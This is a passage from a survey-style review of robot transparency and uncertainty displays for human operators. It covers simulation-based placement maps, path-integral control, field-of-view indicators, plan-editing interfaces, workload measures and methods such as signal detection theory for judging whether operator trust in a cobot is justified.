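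Hu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing where a simulated arm should put an object. Some trials tested whether the objects would tip over and others whether they would slide. In this table, the geometric rule considers only the objects' shapes and weights and allows for a few millimetres of placement error.

| How the robot chose the spot | Tipping failures | Sliding failures |
|---|---|---|
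| Physics with one best estimate | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| Physics with sampled values | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| Geometric rule with a margin for placement error | 0.3% | 32.9% |

Sampling beat the single estimate in both cases, but the simple margin did far better than either for tipping. Tipping depends on how close the object is to the balance point, so keeping it a few millimetres further away prevents most tipping. A margin doesn't help with sliding, because moving a block along a slippery ramp doesn't make it less slippery. When Hu and colleagues combined sampled physics with the margin in a separate test without the arm, failures were below 3% for every type they tried.

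The main comparison varied mass, friction, bounciness and damping, but not the centre of mass. In an added test where the centre of mass was also uncertain, sampling it cut tipping failures from 40.5% to 16.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the extra safety margin from the wider spread. They ran all these robot tests in simulation, so the gains may differ on a real arm.

Running too few simulations can also hide a risk. The live system tries four sets of physical values at each spot. If the true chance of failure is one in four, all four simulations will succeed about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and the spot may look safe. With 16 simulations, this happens only about 1% of the time. Consistent with this, tipping failures in one of Hu and colleagues' tests fell from 36.2% with four samples to 15.3% with 16. More simulations take longer, though, and the coarse map already takes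 more than two seconds to refresh. A detailed map takes over four minutes. A quick check of the chosen spot takes about half a second, which is fast enough to run just before the operator lets go of an object.

Another weakness of the colours is that they show average movement, so a 10% chance of a violent collapse can look the same as a small wobble that is certain to happen. An operator stacking glass would want to know which it was. Letting the operator click on a spot to replay its worst simulation would help.

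Eight people tried the interface on three stacking tasks. They completed 19 of 24 stacks with the coloured map and 17 of 24 without it. Six of the eight preferred having the map. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stack difference is too small to support a conclusion. The version with the map also nudged objects towards stable spots automatically, so any benefit might come from the nudging rather than from seeing the map.

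### When the simulated paths are options

Robots also use simulation to choose their own movements. This produces bundles of lines that look much like a set of possible outcomes but mean something quite different. A common method is model predictive path integral control. The controller starts with a sequence of commands covering perhaps the next second or two, and repeats this cycle many times a second:

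1. Make many copies of the sequence and change each one at random. These changes are called perturbations.
2. Simulate each copy and calculate its cost, J, which is higher for things like collisions and delays.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−(J − Jmin)/λ), where Jmin is the lowest cost in the batch, and rescale the weights so they add up to 1.
4. Average the perturbations using these weights, and add the result to the original commands.
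5. Carry out the first command and start again.

The lowest-cost copy always gets the largest weight. When the setting λ is small, the average stays close to that copy, and increasing λ gives higher-cost copies more influence on it.

Suppose a wheeled robot is heading straight for a post and must turn at least 15 degrees to miss it. In a batch of three, turning 20 degrees left has a cost of 10, turning 20 degrees right has a cost of 10.5, and going straight has a cost of 50 because the robot would hit the post. With λ = 1, the weights before rescaling are 1, about 0.61 and practically zero. Rescaling makes them 0.62 for left and 0.38 for right. The average is 0.62 × 20 − 0.38 × 20, or about 5 degrees to the left, so the robot would hit the post. With λ = 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the left turn, and the robot clears the post.

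A real controller tries many more variations and recalculates quickly, so it often moves to one side of the post in time, but the example still shows that a single displayed line can hide distinct alternatives. With λ = 1, the line runs between two sensible routes, while with λ = 0.1 it shows a sensible route to the left but not that going right was nearly as good. If a small change in the scene made the right-hand route slightly better, the line would jump to the other side of the post, where somebody might be standing.

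A better display would group the simulated paths by which side of the post they pass and draw one line for each group. It shouldn't label those lines 62% and 38%, because these weights are not the robot's chances of going left or right. They depend on λ, and the left turn's weight rises from 62% to over 99% when λ falls from 1 to 0.1, even though the costs stay the same.

The distinction also affects what the operator can do. The lines around the post are choices, so an operator who dislikes the left-hand route can ask for the other one. In Hu and colleagues' twin, each simulation shows a possible outcome of the same action. The operator can't choose how slippery the ramp is, and can only pick a safer action or find out more about the ramp. An interface that draws both kinds of line should make them look different. This applies to current interfaces, since XR-DT, an extended-reality digital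 twin covered later, uses path integral control.

### Uncertainty in the robot's movement

A robot can also signal uncertainty by pausing or slowing down, which an operator can notice without looking at a screen. *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* specifies the timing for an arm that packs pill boxes. If c is the robot's confidence, the arm hovers over the box for 6 × (1 − c) seconds and then takes 10 − 5c seconds to carry it to the package. At 100% confidence, it carries the box in five seconds without hovering. At 19%, it hovers for nearly five seconds and takes about nine to carry the box.

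For the housing grasp, the arm would hover for 1.5 seconds at a predicted success of 0.75, and for 0.9 seconds at 0.85. An operator is unlikely to infer much from a difference of 0.6 seconds, and the pause wouldn't show whether the problem was the part's identity or the grip. The slower carrying motion would come too late to warn of a fumble because the arm would already have picked up the part.

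The online raters recognised low confidence from the arm's movement 97% of the time, but got only about half the high-confidence and 100%-confidence clips right. Movement seems to be a good way to show that something may be wrong, but not how likely that is. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) similarly criticises most earlier work for reducing uncertainty to a yes-or-no signal, a single probability, an impending failure or a gesture suited to one situation. It proposes adjustable features of motion that could express different degrees of uncertainty.

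Movement is better suited to showing which object the robot is heading for. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tests this with an arm that helps a person reach one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Direct paths to the two boxes look nearly the same at first, so the arm moves in a way meant to reveal its target early. Fifteen people used the arm and rated how intuitive it was. In an earlier simulation, the researchers had paused the task halfway to ask questions about transparency. They considered this disruptive and unsafe with a real arm, so the real-arm trials did not directly test whether people could tell which box it was heading for.

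### Does showing the whole belief help?

The most direct test comes from Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, who varied how much of a robot's belief people could see or hear. Twenty-five participants steered an arm with a game controller while software guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The command sent to the arm was

(1 − α) × the person's command + α × the robot's command

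where α rose as the software became more confident in its guess. If it guessed wrong, the arm pulled towards the wrong object, and the person had to steer against it.

Each participant did two tasks in six conditions. In the shelving task, they put bottles and condiments on the correct shelves. In the sorting task, they picked three items out of a clutter of six and put them in recycling bins. Five of the conditions used the same robot controller, and the sixth, the baseline, was joystick control without assistance. After each task, participants chose their favourite condition.

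| Condition | What the participant saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | No assistance and no feedback | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | Nothing about the robot's guess | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the likeliest object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes, names and scores for all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse auditory | The name of the new object when the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
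| Rich auditory | Names and scores of candidates above 40% | 0% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback improved agreement on the goal, measured as the share of time the robot's guess matched the object the task called for. They also reduced corrections, which Belsare and colleagues measured indirectly by counting how often the robot's guess changed. Since the controller was the same, they reasoned that fewer changes meant people were steering more steadily. Both improvements over assistance without feedback were statistically significant in both tasks. The four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly from one another, so showing the whole belief had no consistent benefit over naming the most likely object.

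This result makes sense here because the robot was uncertain about what the participant wanted, which the participant already knew. Participants only needed the display to show them whether the robot had guessed right. If it had picked the bottle and they wanted the can, it made little difference whether its confidence in the bottle was 60% or 90%. The housing example is different because the operator may not know which housing is in the feeder or whether the grip will hold. The finding is therefore weak evidence against showing probabilities of physical outcomes.

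The rich auditory version also left out some of the robot's uncertainty, because it mentioned only objects that scored above 40%. If the scores add up to 100%, that means at most two objects. With a belief of 70% in one object and 30% in another, the robot would mention only the first. Participants still found the speech distracting, particularly when the guess kept changing, because they could not skip it as they could skip numbers on a screen. One participant had liked the numbers for shelving but said they had not looked at them in the cluttered sorting task.

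Trust increased less consistently than performance. Participants rated their trust on a 7-point scale after each condition. After Belsare and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only sparse visual feedback in the sorting task raised trust significantly, from 4.56 without feedback to 5.52. In the shelving task, trust was 4.40 without feedback and 5.28 with the same display. This difference is almost as large but was not significant after the correction, so the study is poor evidence that the display raises trust only in cluttered scenes. In a questionnaire at the end, participants reported more trust and better understanding with visual feedback than with speech.

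Schömbs and colleagues' main experiment is closer to the operator's decision in the housing example because participants did not already know the answer. Thirty-six participants packed pill boxes alongside a real robot arm after hearing that a factory mishap might have made some pills defective. The robot indicated how confident it was that each of its boxes was fine. For 18 participants, it used an icon array on a phone attached to the arm, and for the other 18, it hovered and slowed down. Participants then decided whether each package was ready to ship or needed more testing.

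Everyone worked through three batches of ten boxes. In the low-confidence batch, most boxes had a confidence of 15% to 25%, and in the high-confidence batch, most had 90% or more. Two boxes in each of these batches had a confidence from the other batch's range. In the third batch, every box had a confidence of 100%.

| Result | Icon array | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Average packages shipped per batch of ten | 4.7 | 7.0 |
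| Participants who shipped all ten in the 100% batch | 7 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Participants who changed a decision in the 100% batch | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

Participants in both groups shipped more packages when the robot was more confident, averaging 1.9 from the low-confidence batch, 7.2 from the high-confidence batch and 8.4 from the 100% batch. The icon array made participants more cautious overall. Many who saw it set a cut-off, typically between 90% and 95%, whereas those who watched the arm tended to judge the robot simply as confident or not. The icon array also made some people suspicious of a robot that was certain about every box.

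Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the robot was 100% confident, and by that rule the movement group did better in the 100% batch. But that rule is right only if the robot's confidence was justified, which participants had no way to check. Testing a few boxes after ten perfect scores in a row may have been sensible. The movement group's extra shipments also have a downside if they include boxes at 90% confidence, since one in ten of those might contain defective pills.

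The icon-array group estimated the robot's average scores for the three batches at 48%, 73% and 76%. The last figure is surprisingly low, since every icon in that batch was lit. The wording of the question may explain it. Participants were asked for the robot's average "uncertainty", but their answers were treated as confidence, so anyone who took the question literally would have answered zero for the 100% batch.

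Neither the type of display nor the level of confidence had a significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the robot. Schömbs and colleagues conclude that conveying uncertainty does not affect trust, but the experiment can't establish this because every participant saw some signal of the robot's confidence, and there was no comparison group without one. Participants also never learned whether a box was actually defective, so they could not adjust their trust to how often the robot was right.

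## Do operators understand and work better when they see the plan?

An operator may trust a robot without knowing what it will do next, so trust ratings can't show whether a display helps. Questions with checkable answers are a better test. In the housing example, an experimenter could ask whether the camera can see the part, which fixture the arm will move to, or why it has stopped, and compare the answers with the robot's own data. They could also time the work and count the bad grasps that the operator lets through. Belsare and colleagues used a similar measure, goal agreement, which rose with every kind of feedback they tried. Displays that have done well on such tests have mostly done so by giving people a specific fact that they needed and could not see for themselves.

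### Knowing what the robot can see

People tend to assume that a robot sees as widely as they do. Human vision spans more than 180 degrees from side to side, but the camera in Pepper, a humanoid robot, covers 54.4 degrees. Somebody who asks Pepper for a cup at the far end of the table may be asking for an object it has never detected.

In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of showing this limit, using a real Pepper robot and a see-through headset. Their 41 participants built a model aeroplane from parts on the robot's table. For each part, they guessed whether Pepper could see it, then asked for it if they thought so and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. The headset showed Pepper with deeper eye sockets, blocks beside its eyes, panels running from its eyes to the table, or blocks on the table at the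 edges of its view.

| Indicator | Correct guesses | Time to decide | Confidence (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 5.7 | 24 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s | 5.6 | 25 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s | 5.3 | 23 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 81% | 6.6 s | 6.2 | 23 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s | 5.9 | 20 |

Without an indicator, participants scored 66%, barely better than the roughly 62.5% they would have scored by assuming that Pepper could see everything. Two of the four parts were always in Pepper's view, one was always outside it, and the fourth was in view half the time. Wang and colleagues' follow-up tests compared each indicator with a 50% guessing rate, which is too low a benchmark. Compared with 62.5%, the blocks beside the eyes hardly helped, but the blocks on the table and the deeper eye sockets still did well.

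The percentages rest on few guesses, since each person made only one per indicator. Participants guessed correctly 19 out of 20 times with the blocks on the table and 17 out of 21 times with the panels. They always saw these two indicators last, after the deeper eye sockets, so some of their success may reflect practice. Wang and colleagues limited this effect by not telling people whether their guesses were right.

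Comments from the four people who guessed wrong with the panels suggest that they took the panels for beams of vision and concluded that Pepper could see the parts behind them. A see-through headset can add light to a scene but can't block any, so the parts stayed visible through panels meant to hide them. The panels were still quicker to use than the blocks on the table, probably because they led the eye back to the robot. Some participants had to work out how the blocks were related to Pepper.

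Participants' confidence hardly varied. Without any indicator, a third of their guesses were wrong, yet they rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7, almost the same as with the most accurate indicator. Asking operators whether they understand what a robot can see is therefore a poor way to measure their understanding.

For a cobot, the equivalent display would outline the part of the bench that its camera covers. The outline would mark only the limit of what the cobot could detect, because its software can fail to recognise a hammer even in full view of the camera.

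### Anticipating the robot's next move

It is harder to test whether people know where a moving robot is and where it will go next, because they can look up and check. Researchers usually freeze the task without warning, hide the scene and ask questions. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, did this with 30 people in a cluttered room set up to resemble a search-and-rescue site.

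A robot dog went ahead to find tables, and the participant followed, solving a word puzzle at each one. Half the participants saw the robot's position and the next 4.5 metres of its path on a phone map. The other half saw the same information through augmented-reality glasses, which drew the path as arrows on the floor, marked the robot even when obstacles hid it, and showed a small map in the corner of the view. Along the way, a remote-controlled car crossed the participant's path, an obstacle hung at head height, and a person walked in.

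Qu and colleagues froze the task three times. Each time, they asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, one for each of the three levels of situation awareness. At the first freeze, for example, participants had to say where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it could hit them if they stood still.

The glasses helped only with perceiving the robot, and even this advantage is uncertain. At the first stop, 13 of 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of 15 with the phone. But when Qu and colleagues analysed the robot questions on their own, the effect of the glasses on perception was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The glasses did not improve people's understanding of the robot's movement or their predictions of where it would go. The two groups did not differ significantly on the nine questions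 about the surroundings.

This result is disappointing for augmented reality, but it doesn't necessarily count against showing the plan. Both groups could see the planned path, so the experiment compared places to draw the plan and didn't test whether drawing it helps. The plan was also unusually dependable, because a researcher steered the robot along a fixed route. Both groups would have had a harder job with a robot that recomputed its path every second.

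A headset worked better in Rosen and colleagues' collision-judging task, where participants mainly had to study the arm's motion. Qu's participants also had to find their way through the room and avoid obstacles, which is closer to the work of an operator with several things to watch.

### Understanding how the robot decides

A path shows what the robot will do, but not what would make it do something else. *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) describes FAMILIAR, a robot program designed to be easy to follow so that people can learn what would change the robot's actions. The program consists of behaviours, such as following a person, and each behaviour has preconditions, such as seeing a person and receiving the right command. It runs one behaviour at a time, and only when that behaviour's preconditions hold.

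The live display shows an icon and a current value for each sensor, and a box for each behaviour. Precondition icons turn green when the condition holds and red when it doesn't, and the box for the running behaviour lights up and grows. If the robot doesn't follow somebody, a red icon shows which precondition isn't met.

In an online experiment, 81 people had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in an apartment by leading it to each area and typing the right commands. They all first watched a video of about eight minutes on how the program worked, and they could all see the boxes. Some also got the live values and colours, some completed a tutorial in which they built the robot's behaviours themselves by filling in forms, and some got both.

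| Group | Average score on questions about behaviours | Taught all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 35% | 65% |
| Live display | 45% | 81% |
| Programming tutorial | 70% | 60% |
| Both | 58% | 60% |

The live display did not significantly improve knowledge. Each question offered three statements to choose from, so guessing would score about 33%. People with neither aid averaged 39% across the whole test, even though the video had covered every answer, so they evidently retained little from watching it once.

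The higher success rate with the live display is encouraging, but chance could easily produce a gap of 17 of 21 people against 13 of 20. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that these participants learned something the questions missed. The participants may also not have needed to learn it, because someone who sees a red icon next to the speech sensor can type the missing command without knowing the general rule. That may be enough for an operator who only has to get the robot moving again, as long as the display stays on.

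Programming, by contrast, clearly taught people how behaviours work, but they did no better at the task. Of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot a single area, 14 were in the two programming groups. Some had spent too long on the tutorial, and others never finished it.

Across all the groups, people who completed the task scored higher on the knowledge test. Hindemith and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge improves the interaction. Knowledge may have helped, but the test came after the task, and people whose robot was responding correctly had more chance to see how it worked.

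Knowing the rules should also help people notice when a robot breaks them. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) studied how explaining a robot's technical concepts affects people's ideas about it. Hindemith and colleagues later reported that explaining what the robot could do had helped people recognise faulty interactions in videos, but only about a third could detect errors from the way its state machine worked. A state machine is a kind of control program that moves between predefined states, and its many connections are hard for newcomers to trace.

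### Finding and fixing mistakes in a plan

Operators also need to fix bad plans. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for doing this with two robot arms at a kitchen table. The user types an instruction such as "clean the table", and a large language model turns it into a list of steps. A simulated copy of the arms then carries out the steps with realistic physics, so the user can see whether a dropped bowl lands in the box or falls off the edge. The user can open a step, such as picking up a cup, and replay its smaller movements one at a time. They can also change a target position or rewrite the instruction. When the simulation looks right, the user can run the plan on the real arms.

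Thirty-five people each used three versions of the interface to set the table, prepare a snack or clear up. The full version worked as described. A reduced version showed the main steps but did not let people open or edit them, and the most basic version hid the list of steps. All three included the simulation, so the experiment tested how much the written plan helped people who could already watch the outcome.

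Participants rated the full version higher than the basic one for control (3.50 against 3.15) and transparency (4.77 against 4.34). Both differences were statistically significant, but each was only about a third of the typical spread between participants. The reduced version's ratings did not differ significantly from either of the others, so there is no good evidence that a read-only list of steps was enough to raise them.

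The full version did not significantly improve usability ratings or the number of subtasks completed. People using it felt more in control, revised their plans more (about 6.9 times on average, compared with 3.7 in the basic version), and ran more simulations. Their transparency ratings don't establish that they understood the robot better, because Schroder and colleagues did not test whether people could predict what the arms would do.

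Six participants complained that similar instructions had produced different plans, as can happen with probabilistic programs. The language model sometimes changed the order of the steps, which left an arm in a position from which it couldn't reach the next target. The list of steps showed the new order but not why it would fail. At the end, one participant still didn't understand why the same instructions had worked in one trial and failed in the next two. A warning beside the unreachable step would probably have helped more than another view of the whole plan.

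An online experiment published in 2022 shows that a well-chosen explanation can help people teach a cobot. The cobot had to assemble a nine-part kit but lacked some of the rules about which parts go before others. Participants watched recordings of its attempts, then picked a new rule from three options, only one of which was correct. They could also ask why the cobot had chosen a part. For half of the participants, its answer listed the parts already in place and the parts it considered possible next. For the other half, it said only that its program had selected the part.

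With the fuller explanation, 18 of 21 people supplied every missing rule without a mistake, compared with 9 of 21 without it. The experiment had 67 participants, but the other 25 saw both explanations side by side, so we can't tell from their results which one helped them teach. The researchers also discarded 29 of the original 71 sessions in the first comparison, some because the participant had never asked for an explanation. The result is therefore better evidence about people who ask for explanations than about operators who don't.

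Pietras, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Reasoning Architecture for Transparent Collaborative Disassembly*, found a similar benefit with an interface for programming robots to take products apart. Their software uses an ontology, a formal description of objects, actions and the relations between them. It works out which actions are currently possible and explains errors. In a comparison of two groups, with 30 people in total, showing participants this information significantly reduced programming time and errors.

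These two interfaces narrowed the user's next choice. The assembly explanation listed the parts the cobot could place according to its rules, so a part that didn't belong on the list was a clue to the missing rule. SHRIMP's list gave people much more to inspect, but the simulation had already shown them most failures, and they still had to work out the cause.

### Workload and stress

Most of these experiments measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is worse.

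Adding visual information did not reliably raise the workload score. In the field-of-view experiment, average workload stayed between 20 and 25 with every indicator, and most comparisons showed moderate statistical evidence of no difference. But each judgement took only about ten seconds, so the experiment is a weak test of how demanding the display would be after a full shift.

Qu and colleagues also found no significant difference between the glasses and the phone on any part of the questionnaire. With only 15 people in each group, they could have missed a real difference. Average frustration, for example, was 39 with the glasses and 31 with the phone. The phone users blinked more and held their gaze still for longer, which Qu and colleagues interpret as a sign of higher mental load. But reading a small screen may itself make people hold their gaze still, so the eye data don't establish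 that the phone was more mentally demanding.

Detailed editing did raise workload in SHRIMP, where the average score was 38 with the full version and 30 with the read-only list. When Schroder and colleagues looked at the tasks separately, the increase was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three. One participant who did that task thought the editing tools were unnecessary because the positions were already correct. Hindemith and colleagues' programming groups likewise gave their interface lower usability ratings, even though they had learned more.

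The kind of display matters as well, as the extra mental demand of full virtual reality in Tornberg and colleagues' experiment suggests.

A person can find a task easy and still feel stressed beside a moving arm, but none of the field-of-view, search, SHRIMP or apartment experiments measured stress directly. The closest measure is the frustration item, which can't separate annoyance at the software from unease about the robot.

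### When the display competes for attention

Eye tracking from the search-and-rescue experiment helps explain why the glasses did not make people more aware of the room. Phone users spent 65% of their fixation time (when their eyes rested on something) looking at the phone. People with glasses spent only 35% of theirs on the small map, but another 28% on the virtual arrows and markers. Both groups spent about 30% looking at the physical room.

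Participants didn't seem to notice this. Glasses users agreed less strongly than phone users that the display drew their attention away from their surroundings (an average of 3.6 versus 4.3 on a five-point scale), but they answered questions about those surroundings no better. An operator wearing a headset may similarly face the bench throughout a shift and still look mainly at the graphics drawn over it.

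Qu and colleagues had already dimmed the markers and kept the path lines steady to reduce distraction. They recommend using fewer of them, for instance by replacing a continuous path with signs at important turning points, but have not tested this.

A display is most useful when it shows a hidden fact that bears on a decision the operator has time to make, such as the limit of the camera's view or a missing assembly rule. It is especially useful when the task is new or difficult, because the operator has no experience to rely on. When the task is familiar and the robot is doing it correctly, extra detail gives the operator more to read and little to act on. If something else in the room could cause harm, looking at the display also takes the operator's attention away from it.

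For the housing cobot, this suggests showing different information at different times. The operator could see an outline of the camera's coverage area while setting up the feeder, and only the next action during normal running. If the belief in housing A fell to 0.7, the interface could show both candidates and ask the operator to look at the part. The full history and individual movements could stay one click away for diagnosing a fault.

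Practice might change the balance. Qu and colleagues expect floor markings to need less direct attention as people get used to them, and Schroder's participants became more successful over their three trials. But these were short sessions with newcomers. The field-of-view, search, SHRIMP, apartment and cobot-teaching experiments together had 254 participants, and none set out to recruit industrial operators. The field-of-view participants came from a university and had an average age of 21, and the cobot-teaching researchers accepted only people with no related education or occupation.

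A physical robot was present for 106 of the 254 participants. The other 148 took part online, with a simulated robot or recordings of a real one. Of those 106, only the 35 SHRIMP users worked with a robot whose program could produce a different plan for the same instruction.

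## How can one tell whether an operator's trust is justified?

When Belsare and colleagues drew a box around the object their robot had guessed, average trust in the sorting task rose by about one point on a 7-point scale. This brought trust closer to the robot's actual reliability if people had doubted a robot that usually guessed correctly, but further from it if they already trusted the robot too much. We can't tell which happened from the trust score alone, because no point on a 7-point scale corresponds to a robot that succeeds three times in four.

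For people who trust a robot too much, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends showing them when it may fail, and for those who trust it too little, demonstrating what it can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) makes a similar case for technology in general. A good interface may therefore raise some operators' trust and lower others', leaving the average unchanged.

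### Averages, single plans and reasons

If a cobot's plans succeed 75% of the time and the operator believes this, the operator's trust matches the robot's average reliability. But that doesn't help much in deciding which plans to stop. Someone who accepted three plans in four at random would also match the average, and would let through about three-quarters of the bad ones. To be useful as a supervisor, the operator needs discrimination, which means accepting good plans more often than bad ones.

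An operator can discriminate well for poor reasons. For example, if the arm happens to hesitate before most bad grasps, the operator may learn to stop it whenever it hesitates, which works until a software update removes the hesitation. Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. For the housing cobot, these would be its record of successful lifts, its use of outlines to identify parts, and its intended use with two particular housings. An operator who knows only the record has no reason to expect trouble when a supplier delivers a third housing with a similar outline.

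Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, use the term "justified trust" for confidence in a robot that meets people's expectations and communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. Both conditions concern the robot, so the definition seems to cover an operator who trusts such a robot without ever looking at its display. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from automation research, under which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

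An experimenter can test what operators' trust depends on by changing one thing at a time. Blurring the camera makes the cobot less reliable, while repainting the arm does not. If operators stop more plans after the blurring but not after the repainting, their trust is responding to something relevant. If smoother motion makes them trust the cobot more while the camera is still blurred, their trust is responding to something irrelevant.

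### An invented example with 100 plans

In an invented example, a cobot proposes 100 plans, of which 75 would succeed and 25 would fail. Operators accept or stop each plan, first without a display, then with display X, then with display Y. An unnecessary stop counts as a loss of 1, and a failed action as a loss of 5.

| Invented result | No display | Display X | Display Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted (of 75) | 60 | 72 | 66 |
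| Bad plans accepted (of 25) | 15 | 23 | 5 |
| All plans accepted | 75 | 95 | 71 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 74 | 86 |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 0.59 | 0.35 | 2.02 |
| Total cost | 90 | 118 | 34 |

Without a display, operators accept 75 of 100 plans, which matches the robot's success rate. But they accept 15 of the 25 bad plans and reject 15 good ones.

Display X raises acceptance to 95 plans and correct decisions from 70 to 74, but accepting every plan would give 75 correct decisions. The operators now stop only two bad plans. The 23 failures cost 115 and the three unnecessary stops cost 3, a total of 118. Display Y lowers acceptance slightly, to 71 plans, but only five of those fail, so the total cost falls to 34.

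Signal detection theory, a method for studying judgements made on imperfect evidence, can separate a change in discrimination from a change in willingness to accept. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people catch a system's errors. In the cobot's case, each plan gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Good plans look better on average, but impressions vary, so those of good and bad plans form two overlapping bell curves. The operator accepts any plan that looks better than some cut-off. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

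d′ = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of bad plans accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With display Y, operators accept 88% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of 1.175 − (−0.842), or about 2.02. An operator who accepts good and bad plans at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

The response bias c measures the cut-off and is minus the average of the same two z values. A negative c means a tendency to accept. It is −0.55 without a display, −1.58 with X and −0.17 with Y. Display X mostly made operators more willing to accept whatever the robot proposed, whereas Y mostly helped them tell the plans apart.

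X is better than no display only if a failure is less than 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, as it might be when the robot is sorting soft toys. Y is better than no display however the two are weighted, because it reduces both. If a failure is five times as bad as an unnecessary stop, even stopping every plan would bring the total harm to 75, compared with 90 without a display. Operators who can barely tell good plans from bad would do better to check them all.

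Reliable d′ values also require more data than one might expect. If operators using X had stopped one more bad plan, their d′ would have been 0.58, almost the same as without a display. The formula assumes that operators' impressions of good and bad plans vary by the same amount, which may be wrong if some bad plans send the robot straight toward a fixture and others merely involve the wrong housing. An experimenter should therefore report the acceptance shares as well as d′, preferably for each kind of fault.

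People's actual discrimination can be closer to the first column than the third. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. In the four datasets that included explanations of the AI's answers, the explanations did not clearly improve discrimination overall.

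Unlike the operators in the invented example, these people tended to reject advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall. None of the tasks involved a robot, and an operator may find a bad motion easier to spot than a fake video. Still, the results are a good reason to measure discrimination before assuming that an explanation has improved it.

### What questionnaires and decisions can tell

Questionnaires are the easiest way to ask about trust, but they don't all cover the same thing. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares two common ones. In the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, people mostly judge the robot's performance, for example what percentage of the time it was reliable. The Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale puts more weight on how the interaction felt, with items such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy".

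An experimenter can compare an answer of 75% with the robot's actual record, but can't check a report of unease in the same way. Unease still matters, because a reliable robot can be unpleasant to work beside. In the 2026 experiment, the industrial scale had an internal consistency of 0.95 out of 1, meaning people answered its items in closely related ways. This doesn't show that their trust was justified, since people could answer just as consistently about an unreliable robot.

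People who are generally inclined to trust machines can still supervise them carefully. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

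Decisions to accept or stop a plan are better evidence of reliance, if someone also records whether the plan was good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which people agreed with the AI, and eight reported the switch fraction, the share in which people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. In the invented example, the agreement fraction would rank X first.

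Even a correct acceptance may have little to do with trust. An operator who has already seen that the part is housing A will accept a plan for housing A whatever they think of the robot. To separate the two, many researchers record a first decision before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible results when exactly one of the two is right:

| Who was right at first | The person keeps their answer | The person switches |
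|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| The AI | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

From these, researchers calculate how often people kept a correct answer despite wrong advice, and how often they switched from a wrong answer after correct advice. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review took this approach.

Asking for the operator's answer before showing the robot's belief would suit the housing example, where the operator could name the part unaided. It fits less well when the question is whether an elbow will clear a fixture, because the operator may have no opinion until the display shows the path. The extra question also changes the operator's task, since someone who has just committed to "housing B" may defend that answer more stubbornly than someone who only had to press "proceed" or "stop".

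### Gaze, movement and models of trust

Stopping work for a questionnaire is awkward, so some researchers try to infer trust from the way people look and move. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried this with a cobot that poured the contents of one beaker into another that a person held steady. Participants were told the chemicals were hazardous, but the beakers contained coarse salt.

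Fourteen students and research staff each did the task 16 times. The software varied how long the arm took to reach the pouring position, how far it stayed from the person's body and how high it poured. After each new motion, participants compared it with their favourite so far and chose the one that better promoted trust. Each person made 15 choices, for a total of 210.

The team used a motion-tracking suit to estimate people's gaze from the direction of their head. They also measured how far the head moved from its starting point, how well the hand's speed matched the robot's, how soon the person began to move, and features of the arm's motion, such as its smoothness. A combination of three machine-learning models predicted people's choices with 84.07% accuracy.

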